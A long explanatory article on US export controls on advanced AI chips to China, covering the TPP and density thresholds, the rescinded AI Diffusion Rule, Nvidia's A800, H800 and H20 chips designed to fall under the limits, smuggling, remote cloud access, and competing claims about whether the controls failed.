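# Have US export controls on advanced AI chips failed? Smuggling, cloud access, lobbying and the case for tightening

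## What do the chip export controls restrict, and what are they for?

US export controls on advanced AI chips require sellers to get a federal license before shipping certain very fast processors to China and a number of other countries. Related rules cover the memory those processors need and chipmaking machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issued the first of these regulations on October 7, 2022 and has rewritten them several times since. Supporters and critics disagree about whether the controls have worked, partly because they disagree about what the rules cover and what the government hoped to achieve.

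### Why AI depends on a few kinds of chip

A modern AI model is a neural network, which in practice is a very long list of numbers called parameters. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. To produce one word of an answer, a computer repeatedly multiplies its input by those parameters and adds up the products. Most of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than a laptop's general-purpose processor. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first built to draw images for video games, suit this work, and the American company Nvidia has since redesigned them for AI. Its H100, launched in 2022, became the chip that others are usually compared with. To add up a mixed collection of chips, analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents" (H100e) and call the total "compute", meaning computing power for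 AI.

An AI chip's performance depends on how fast it does arithmetic, reads parameters from memory and exchanges results with other chips. Any of these can be the bottleneck, and US rules have at one time or another set limits on arithmetic, memory and links. Nvidia lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the standard H100, which the chip can read at 3.35 terabytes a second, and a link to other chips that carries 900 gigabytes a second. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and place right beside the processor.

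Which bottleneck matters depends on whether chips are training a model or running it. In training, a developer feeds a model huge amounts of text and adjusts its parameters slightly after each batch to reduce its errors. The largest training runs use many thousands of chips together for weeks or months, so slow links between chips waste much of their time. Running the finished model to answer questions, called inference, takes far fewer chips per question, and memory speed often limits how fast it runs. Total demand for inference is large only because so many people ask questions. Nvidia projected that its H100 would train GPT-3 up to 4 times faster than its predecessor, the A100, and run inference on a much larger model up to 30 times faster. These are marketing figures, but they show how much a chip's advantage can vary with the task. A limit that hampers training may therefore leave inference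 almost unaffected.

A company that can buy only older chips can still do the job, and the main drawback is that it spends more money and uses more electricity. Nvidia cites April 2026 benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which the older H100 produced a million tokens (word fragments) for about $0.09 and the newer B200 did so for about $0.02. The two tests used different software, so the hardware does not account for the whole gap.

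Very few companies can make chips like these. Nvidia designs the H100, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it, fitting 80 billion transistors onto each chip with one of its most advanced processes (Nvidia, 2024). Printing such small features requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and its engineers need years of practice before most of the chips on each silicon wafer work. Because there are so few suppliers, nearly all of them in the United States or friendly countries, the US government can hope to cut off supply by restricting a handful of companies.

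### How the law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes BIS to write the Export Administration Regulations and keep a list of goods that need a license for export to some destinations. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the chip rules, added several entries to that list, including 3A090 for fast chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them.

A license requirement is not quite a ban, because the seller can still apply for a license. BIS and other agencies judge the application under a policy that BIS has announced in advance. The policy may be a "presumption of denial", which means the seller should expect a refusal, "case-by-case review", which leaves the outcome open, or a "presumption of approval". The policy also affects how many companies apply, since few bother when they expect a refusal. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced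 Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips bound for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and BIS estimated that sellers would file 100 more applications a year as a result.

Whether a chip sale needs a license can depend on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the strictest chip rules apply to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau is not in the group, so the rules name it separately. The chip requirement of October 2022 applied only to China. A year later BIS extended it to all of D:5 and to two more groups, D:1 and D:4, because it was worried about goods reaching China through third countries. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) counts 43 countries in all under the extended requirement.

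The buyer's identity can also trigger the requirement. Since November 2023 a seller has needed a license to supply any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company itself is located. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese, as BIS reminded exporters in guidance dated May 31, 2026. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign organizations that may not receive US technology without a license. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments approves each addition, according to the BIS press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). BIS also warned in the release that if a foreign government keeps blocking its inspectors from checking on a buyer, the buyer may be added to the list. The October 2022 rule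 tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organizations already on the list, four of which ran supercomputers that the US government believed were used for nuclear weapons work.

A third trigger is how the goods will be used. Certain goods need a license if they are going into a supercomputer in China or a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips.

These controls would achieve little if they applied only to exports from the United States, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. BIS therefore also uses the foreign direct product rule, which it described in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) as a claim of jurisdiction over certain foreign goods made with US technology, software or tools. For example, US law treats an advanced chip made by TSMC in Taiwan as a product of US technology because engineers designed it with American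 software and some of the factory's machines are American. Anyone who ships it from Taiwan to Shanghai needs a US license, even if neither the seller nor the buyer is American. The rule has separate versions that cover only particular combinations of goods, destinations and buyers. BIS added two in October 2022, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers.

The October 2022 package also restricted the equipment for making chips. These rules covered factories in China that produce logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below with the three-dimensional transistors that modern processors use, and set similar thresholds for memory chips. Americans needed a license to help such factories, even if they shipped nothing. Without these rules, China could have responded to the limits on chip exports by making the chips itself.

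### Total processing performance

To decide which chips are "advanced", BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The definition appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A "MAC" is one multiply-and-add step, D = A × B + C, and MacTOPS is how many trillion of these steps the chip can in theory do each second. The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles.

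Nvidia advertises a speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Speeds are half as high without it, according to a footnote in a datasheet from Nvidia (2024). Halving the advertised figure to 1,979 and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 16-bit speed of 989.5 trillion operations a second, multiplied by 16, gives the same result. TPP multiplies by bit length to make these results agree, since a chip can do more operations a second on shorter numbers. The same datasheet rounds the 8-bit speed to 4,000, which is why some sources put the H100's TPP at 16,000. A slower version on a plug-in card has a TPP of 12,800.

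BIS pairs TPP with "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Without it, a company could replace one large chip with several small ones, each under the limit. The main lines, in the wording of early 2025, are these:

| Entry | What it covers | Where a license is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (worldwide on paper, under a rule that BIS did not enforce) |
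| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from some close partners |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory | Group D:5 and Macau |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the first threshold. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if its area is about 270 square millimeters or less. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers fall outside the table if their TPP is under 4,800, which excludes most gaming cards.

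Chip designers can avoid numerical limits by making chips that fall just below them, as Nvidia did with the H800 and later the H20. Such limits also make the rules hard to follow. One commenter complained to BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. BIS (2023) disagreed but still simplified the chip limits, and in the 2024 rule it conceded that calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones.

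### The rules in order

- October 2022: BIS requires licenses for fast AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking tools bound for China.
- October 2023: BIS rewrites the chip limits around TPP and density, and extends them to more countries and to Chinese-owned firms abroad.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May announces that it will not enforce it.
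- April to July 2025: the Trump administration requires a license for Nvidia's H20, then agrees to grant licenses.
- December 2025 to January 2026: President Trump says he will allow sales of the faster H200 to China, and BIS moves chips with a TPP under 21,000 to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS requires licenses for chips in data centers that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

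The last entry filled a gap in export control law, which covers goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands. A Chinese company that rents time on chips in another country receives none of these, and BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

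### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious of these measures, the AI Diffusion Rule, never came into operation. BIS published it on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Earlier rules had picked out risky countries and left the rest of the world largely free to buy. This one required a license for every country, with exceptions. Under the rule as described in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could receive chips without a license. For many other countries, BIS would presume approval up to a cap on each country's total. The most sensitive destinations faced a presumption of denial.

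Each customer outside the sensitive countries could receive chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 H100s, without a license. Large cloud companies could obtain a single authorization to build data centers around the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule also placed the first BIS controls on the parameters, or "weights", of the most advanced AI models whose developers keep the weights private.

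The caps would have limited how many chips could pile up in a third country, and therefore how many a smuggler could divert from there or a Chinese tenant could rent. But they also imposed an American quota on governments that had done nothing to attract suspicion. Industry and US partners protested, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but shortly before then the Trump administration's head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. The older controls stayed in force, and BIS did not say what would replace the new rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

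For the next eighteen months, the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations but was not enforced, and exporters could not always tell which of its provisions restated older law. BIS issued its May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies partly to clear up that confusion, pointing out that the requirement for those companies predated the rule and had never lapsed. The November 2026 rescission kept a few provisions, including an exception for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

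### The official aims

BIS gave military and human rights reasons for the October 2022 rule. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous weapons, model nuclear explosions and hypersonic missiles, and watch its own citizens. BIS intended to limit China's access "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests." Although the stated target was a set of uses, the license requirement applied to every buyer in China, including hospitals. This is partly because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. BIS argued that this policy made it hard to tell which goods would end up in military hands. It was writing about Americans who help Chinese chip factories, but the argument applies easily to the chips themselves.

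Three weeks before that rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader goal in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He also pointed to the sanctions on Russia as evidence that export controls could wear down an adversary over time, as well as deny it particular goods. If the lead is meant to cover AI as well as chips, Sullivan's policy could not succeed while Chinese commercial AI flourished, even if it denied chips to the Chinese military.

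Later rules combined these aims with varying emphasis. In 2023 BIS wrote that China wanted advanced chips to train AI models that would help it surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. It also promised to keep the controls narrow. When a member of Congress relayed a warning that foreign suppliers would replace American ones, BIS replied that it shared the concern about putting US companies at a disadvantage. In the December 2024 rule, BIS also targeted China's plan for an "independent and controllable" chip industry and cited newer fears about AI, such as that it could help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction.

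The January 2026 rule, which opened the way for H200 exports, set a more modest standard, with conditions to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities would not exceed those of the United States. That is much closer to the sliding scale than to the largest possible lead. By November 2026 BIS was trying to restrict access to American chips and promote their sale at the same time. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" being the government's new official term for AI), it promised to stop companies from getting around the chip rules by renting computers abroad, and committed itself to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". BIS also oddly disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which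 WilmerHale took as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

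## What would count as failure, and who says the controls have failed?

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the export controls a failure, according to TRT Global's *Kontrol ekspor AS atas chip AI ke China adalah 'kegagalan'*. Eleven months later, after a classified briefing with the CIA and other agencies, two Republican committee chairmen, Rick Crawford and Brian Mast, said the controls "have strengthened America's advantage in the AI Arms Race" (House Intelligence Committee, 2026).

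Both could be right. Huang meant that the controls had given Chinese chipmakers the energy and the government backing to develop faster. Crawford and Mast were talking about the American lead in AI. People who argue about the controls use at least five tests, often without saying which one they mean:

- Did the chips stay out of China? This test counts the restricted chips that got in anyway.
- Does China have less compute than it would have had without controls? Here everything that Chinese companies can use counts, including licensed, smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips.
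- Is Chinese AI further behind American AI than it would otherwise be?
- Did China become self-sufficient in chips sooner? A yes counts against the controls.
- Did the controls deny chips to military users?

The official aims don't settle which test matters most, since BIS stressed military uses and Sullivan stressed the size of the American lead. Mast seems to care about both. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026), he said his goal was "no Chinese military end-users", a much harder standard to meet than a stronger American advantage.

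### How one policy can pass and fail

The table uses invented numbers, in millions of H100-equivalents. The first column shows the compute Chinese companies would have had in some year without any US restrictions, and the second shows what they have under controls.

| Source of compute | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| American chips bought openly | 5.0 | 0 |
| American chips smuggled in | 0 | 0.6 |
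| American chips rented abroad | 0 | 0.6 |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.0 |

Smugglers have brought the equivalent of 600,000 H100s into China, so the controls have not kept the chips out. But China's compute is more than 60% lower than it would have been without the controls. Chinese chip output has more than doubled, which looks like faster progress toward self-sufficiency. The army probably has the chips it wants, because a military project that needs 20,000 chips would use only 1% of the total. The table doesn't show whether Chinese AI has fallen further behind, since that depends on how well Chinese developers make up for scarce chips with better methods.

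The opposite result is also possible. If smuggling stopped and Chinese companies rented 3 million H100e in Malaysia instead, there would be no banned chips in China, but its companies would have access to 3.8 million H100e, nearly twice as much as before.

No government can stop all smuggling, and a policy that prevents most of the trade may still be worthwhile. The policy looks like a failure if the 600,000 smuggled chips are compared with zero, but the more useful comparison is with what would have happened without the policy. Mast made that comparison in January 2026, when the administration was opening the way for H200 sales. If Nvidia's chips were freely on sale to the Chinese Communist Party, he said in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026), "the CCP would likely overtake us in the AI arms race."

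Nobody can observe what would have happened without controls, but license applications hint at the demand. In the applications Mast released in November 2026, sellers requested permission to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, of which BIS approved more than 879,000, according to *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans, 2026). These numbers are only a rough guide, because sellers may apply for more chips than they end up delivering and had little reason to apply for chips that BIS was certain to refuse. The Chinese government has also been trying to do without American chips, according to the research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026). If it would have held back purchases even without US controls, the real figure corresponding to the 5 million in my invented table would be lower, and the controls would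 deserve less credit.

Critics also need to compare what happened with what would have happened without the controls. Strong Chinese AI models show that the controls failed only if the models would have been no stronger with unlimited Nvidia chips. A growing Chinese chip industry doesn't show that the controls backfired, because it might have grown as fast without them.

### "They leak, but they work"

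Crawford and Mast hold a version of this view. They credited the controls with widening the American lead, and in the same statement accused China of trying to "cheat and steal its way to winning" through smuggling, remote access and distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's). Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it issued the 2022 rule, defended the policy in The Wire China's interview *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (2026).

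Rhodium's estimates suggest that the controls can leak without failing. It projects that in 2027 the United States will have about 6 times as much compute as Chinese firms, and that robust enforcement and a rollback of H200 licenses would together raise the ratio to 12. On those numbers, weaker enforcement and the licenses halve the possible US advantage and still leave the country well ahead. But neither ratio measures the gap there would be without controls, so they can't show how much of the existing lead the controls produced and how much might exist simply because American companies bought more chips.

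Two findings would count against this position. One is that Chinese companies obtained, by all routes, about as much compute as they would have bought on an open market. The other is that they had much less compute but their models still kept pace. Defenders should say in advance how much leakage or how small a gap would change their minds. Otherwise they can treat each smuggling case as a reason to tighten the rules and each Chinese shortage as proof that the rules work, and no evidence could count against their position.

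### "They were undermined from inside"

Others blame the government for not carrying out its own policy. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, said in a November 2026 ChinaTalk podcast interview, *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, that the Trump administration "simply hadn't been enforcing the anti-smuggling regulations" it inherited. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to know why the administration "did not carefully vet and reject H200 license applications" and why it adopted no new rules against smuggling (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). In an earlier letter, he and a colleague objected to officials calling advanced chips a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China, writing that this would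 "undermine the core purpose" of the controls (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025).

Mast, who praised the effect of the controls in April, sounded much closer to Meeks by the end of the year. The licenses he made public included approvals for Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War lists as Chinese military companies. That is a failure by his own standard of no military end-users, although both are mainly commercial firms and the listing does not show that the armed forces used the chips. After questioning Huang in December, he complained of "willful blindness" to national security (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). Scissors and Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, accused Washington itself of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit" (*The Nvidia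 Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, 2026).

The most surprising support came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that his department and several others had wanted for months to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips, which it denies. The Commerce Department "has the pen", he said in The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). He added that Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. This seems to conflict with Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200, the H100's successor.

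If the rules were sound and officials sabotaged them, the controls should have worked better when officials were trying harder. Evidence that the controls leaked just as badly under Biden would therefore weaken this position, as would evidence that most of China's extra compute came through routes that no rule covered. There are signs of both. McGuire himself said that before November 2026 rules on remote access "didn't exist at all", so nobody could have enforced them. And while Biden was still president, Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, said the controls on chipmaking were missing their goal. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), he complained of "far too many counterproductive concessions to industry". Industry pressure may still be the explanation, but in that case it began before Trump's second term.

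### "They backfired"

Huang has made this argument for longer than most. He said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% since the start of Biden's presidency, and that the controls had spurred local rivals. In a 2026 interview quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*, he said "we made a mistake, and this mistake is hard to unwind". But Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Tells House Panel* (2026) reported that his prepared testimony to Congress on December 1 included the line "That does not mean every sale should be permitted."

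Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, cited a precedent in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted for a law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US restrictions, which hurt the American industry Congress had meant to protect.

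Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* goes further, arguing that a country dependent on a foreign supplier has little reason to spend heavily on replacing it until the supplier threatens to stop selling. On this reasoning, the United States should have kept China dependent and saved a complete cutoff for a crisis or war, when Chinese companies would have had no time to adapt. Instead, it tightened the rules gradually and gave them years to prepare. Defence24 accepts that Chinese chipmaking still trails TSMC by years, but judges the controls a failure because the gap between Chinese and American AI models is narrowing.

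The weak point is the assumption that China would have stayed dependent without the controls. By Defence24's own account, China's first national chip fund raised $22 billion in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rule, and a competitive Chinese AI industry "would likely have developed anyway". If so, selling more chips would have added to China's compute without doing much to slow its chipmakers. Nvidia's falling market share doesn't show that the controls made its rivals improve faster, because a company barred from selling its best products will lose share even if its rivals make no progress. There is also evidence against faster improvement. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited an analysis that found that critical parts of Huawei's flagship AI chip came from Taiwan and South Korea.

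### "You can't control compute by controlling hardware"

Another objection is that the rules regulate the wrong thing. *The Nvidia Affair*, an opinion piece published in Eurasia Review in late 2026, argues that "controlling a processor's export does not necessarily mean controlling the computing power it provides." Customs officers can inspect a crate of servers, but once the servers are in a data center, customers anywhere can rent them. BIS accepted part of this argument when it announced the November 2026 rule, saying that cloud computing had made it "increasingly possible to access advanced American computing capabilities remotely".

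The skeptics' claim that hardware controls cannot reach rented compute is largely correct about the rules before November 2026, but it goes too far as a claim about any possible chip rule. Someone has to buy a chip before renting it out, and the United States can make the sale depend on whom the buyer rents to, as the new rule does. Remote access is in one respect easier to stop than smuggling, since an owner can cut off a tenant but nobody can easily recover a server from Shenzhen. The next year or two will test the skeptics' claim. A sharp fall in Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers under the new rule would show that hardware controls can reach rented compute, but the skeptics will have been right if the tenants merely move to front companies or to other countries.

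### China's objection

China's Commerce Ministry says the American measures are unjust, which is a separate matter from whether they work. In May 2025 it urged Washington to correct its mistakes and drop "discriminatory" measures, TRT Global reported. The ministry was reacting to US guidance that warned companies against using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's, which it said had damaged a trade deal the two countries had just reached in Geneva. In November 2026 Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's scientific progress rests on independent innovation and open cooperation, and accused the United States of inventing spy stories as a pretext for restrictions, according to Global Times' *Nvidia founder Jensen Huang's abrupt resignation amid politically charged 'Chinese spy' allegations*.

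Documented use of restricted chips by the Chinese armed forces would weaken Beijing's charge that security is a pretext. Proof that leading Chinese models depended on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips would weaken the claim of independent innovation. But American officials give Beijing's charge some support each time they offer to trade the controls away for something else. Meeks's 2025 letter makes a related point, though he presumably does not side with Beijing.

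### What the speakers stand to gain

Nvidia has a financial interest in looser rules. Customers headquartered in China brought in $7.9 billion, about 8% of its revenue, in the three months to July 26, 2026, according to *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (Observer, 2026). The controls already limited those sales, so Nvidia could probably earn more without them. Jensen Huang also has his own conduct to defend. He resigned on November 12, 2026 after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. The board brought him back on November 23, hours after Trump called for his return, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026).

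His testimony to the House committees a week later complicated his position. He said there were "too many points of leakages" between Nvidia and the final user, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). Meeks announced that Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had reached China, after denying it earlier. According to WXXI News, though, Meeks said Huang had conceded only that some American chips had reached China and had not specifically named Nvidia's.

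According to Rhodium Group, the leading advocate of tighter controls is Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which argues that the United States has only a short time to use its lead in compute before AI begins to build its own successors. Anthropic also sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so tighter controls would serve its commercial interest as well as its stated concern about safety. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, called Huang's fall a victory for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies and cast doubt on the spy allegations.

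Legislators and former officials are judging policies they helped to make or hope to change. Estevez and McGuire both served in the administration that wrote the original rules. Mast is the lead sponsor of a bill on chip exports, and Meeks plans public hearings targeting a Republican administration once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Mast's criticism is harder to attribute to party loyalty, because his own party's administration issued the licenses he published.

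## How did Nvidia sell China chips that fell just under the limits?

Some of the strongest complaints about the controls concern chips that Chinese companies bought legally. From late 2022 to April 2025, Nvidia sold them data center chips, mainly the A800, H800 and H20, that it had altered to fall outside the license requirement. Each time BIS rewrote the limits, Nvidia lost one set of products but could use the new limits to design the next.

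### The 2022 limits: cutting the links

The Bureau of Industry and Security's first rule, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Traffic between the chip and its own memory did not count toward the data-exchange threshold.

The controls only just covered the A100, Nvidia's flagship since 2020. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Since the controls applied only to chips that reached both limits, Nvidia could keep the A100's computing speed and cut its links to 400 gigabytes a second. It called the result the A800. It then slowed the links of the H100, whose computing speed was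 more than three times the limit, and sold that chip as the H800.

BIS had reason to limit link speed, since slow links keep chips waiting during training, but chips spend only part of their time exchanging results. Suppose an A100 spends 80% of its time calculating and 20% exchanging results (invented shares). With links at two-thirds of the speed, the exchange takes 1.5 times as long, so each training step takes 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 times as long. Slowing the calculation to two-thirds speed instead would make each step take 1.4 times as long. Engineers can further reduce the delay from slower links by having the chip calculate and communicate at the same time.

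A year later BIS conceded that chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Tom's Hardware reported that by late 2023 Chinese developers were training on H800s without significant problems. The best-known example is DeepSeek, whose models startled American policymakers in early 2025. *The H20 Problem*, a 2025 critique by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites DeepSeek's claim that it trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 H800s. That is a fairly small cluster, and slower links might do more harm in a run on tens of thousands of chips.

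### The 2023 limits: performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test and relied on TPP and performance density. Both altered chips were now over the 4,800 TPP line, the A800 barely and the H800 by a wide margin, and changing their links could not bring them under it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added density "to prevent technical workarounds". Seven chips, each with a TPP of 2,300 and an area of 250 square millimeters, match the arithmetic performance of an H100. But each has a density of 2,300 / 250 = 9.2, well above the 5.92 line, so the seller needs a license. BIS counts only the area of logic circuits made with modern three-dimensional transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with older transistors.

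It does count modern circuits that the maker has switched off, and the H20 takes advantage of that. Nvidia started from the H100's very large die and disabled most of its arithmetic. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives a speed of 296 trillion operations a second, which is the 8-bit figure, and a density of 2.9:

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

Area = 2,368 / 2.9 ≈ 815 square millimeters

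The rule had four ways to catch a data center chip, and the H20 escaped them all:

| Threshold | The H20 |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | About half the limit |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, with density of 5.92 or more | Density about half the limit |
| TPP from 2,400 to 4,800, with density from 1.6 to 5.92 | Density in range, TPP 32 points too low |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, with density from 3.2 to 5.92 | TPP in range, density 0.3 too low |

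The last two are just under the limits. If Nvidia had put the same computing performance on a die smaller than 740 square millimeters, the density would have passed 3.2. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) described the company as "perfectly straddling the line" in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*.

Sellers could still ship a chip that crossed either of the lower limits to China under a BIS exception called Notified Advanced Computing, if they first gave BIS 25 days to object. Nvidia's chips stayed just below those limits, so the company did not have to give notice.

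### Why the H20 was good at running models

Nvidia cut the H20's computing speed to about 15% of the H100's but gave it more and faster memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes at 4.0 terabytes a second, against 80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes a second on the standard H100. BIS no longer limited the speed of links between chips, so the H20's were back at the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second, as Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* noted.

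To write one token of an answer, a chip normally reads every parameter of the model from memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, the H20 reads those 70 gigabytes in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in 20.9. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per parameter, takes the H20 less than half a millisecond, so its low computing power hardly matters here. Serving one user, the H20 could write about 57 tokens a second and the H100 about 48. The H20's 19% lead is close to the "over 20%" that Patel and colleagues estimated for running language models.

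The H20's advantage shrinks when a provider serves many people at once. The chip can read the model's parameters from memory once for a whole batch of users, but the arithmetic grows with each user. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. The gap is smaller in practice because the chip must also read each user's conversation from memory, but the H20 is still not better than the H100 for all inference. It does best with long conversations and small batches, and worst when it must process a long document before answering.

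### How many Nvidia sold

The research group Epoch AI estimates sales from Nvidia's revenue and typical prices. Its quarterly figures for these chips could be off by 25% or more in either direction.

| Chip | On sale for China | Chips sold | In H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023, about 12 months | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | March to October 2023, about 7 months | 116,000 | 116,000 |
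| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025, about 14 months | 963,000 in 2024 | 144,000 in 2024 |

NVIDIA (2025) reported another $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025. That would be roughly 400,000 chips at the average price of about $11,400 that Epoch AI uses.

The last column measures only arithmetic speed. By that measure, all the H20s sold in 2024 added slightly less compute than the A800s and H800s before them, although Nvidia sold four times as many H20s. Measured by how fast they read memory, those H20s were equivalent to about 1.15 million H100s. The H20 therefore added little to China's capacity to train large models but a great deal to its capacity to run them.

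### Stockpiling and the lag between design and rule

Advance notice of a rule lets buyers stock up. BIS put the October 2022 chip limits into force two weeks after announcing them, and later argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. The October 2023 rule allowed 30 days, but the government told Nvidia to stop shipping H800s on October 23, within a week of the announcement. Epoch AI's estimate of H800 sales rises from 32,000 in the second quarter of 2023 to 57,000 in the third. This is probably not evidence of a rush to buy, because Epoch AI assumes that the two China chips made up a steady 20% or so of Nvidia's sales, which were soaring everywhere.

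The signs are stronger for the H20. By early April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth, or about 1.3 million chips by the Institute for Progress's estimate, more than Nvidia had sold in all of 2024. Fear of a ban may explain part of this, though Reuters in February linked rising orders to the popularity of DeepSeek's models, which companies needed chips to run. On April 9 the government told Nvidia that H20 exports to China now needed a license. Nvidia had to hold back $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, so most of the chips ordered had probably not arrived. The government partly reversed the decision that summer.

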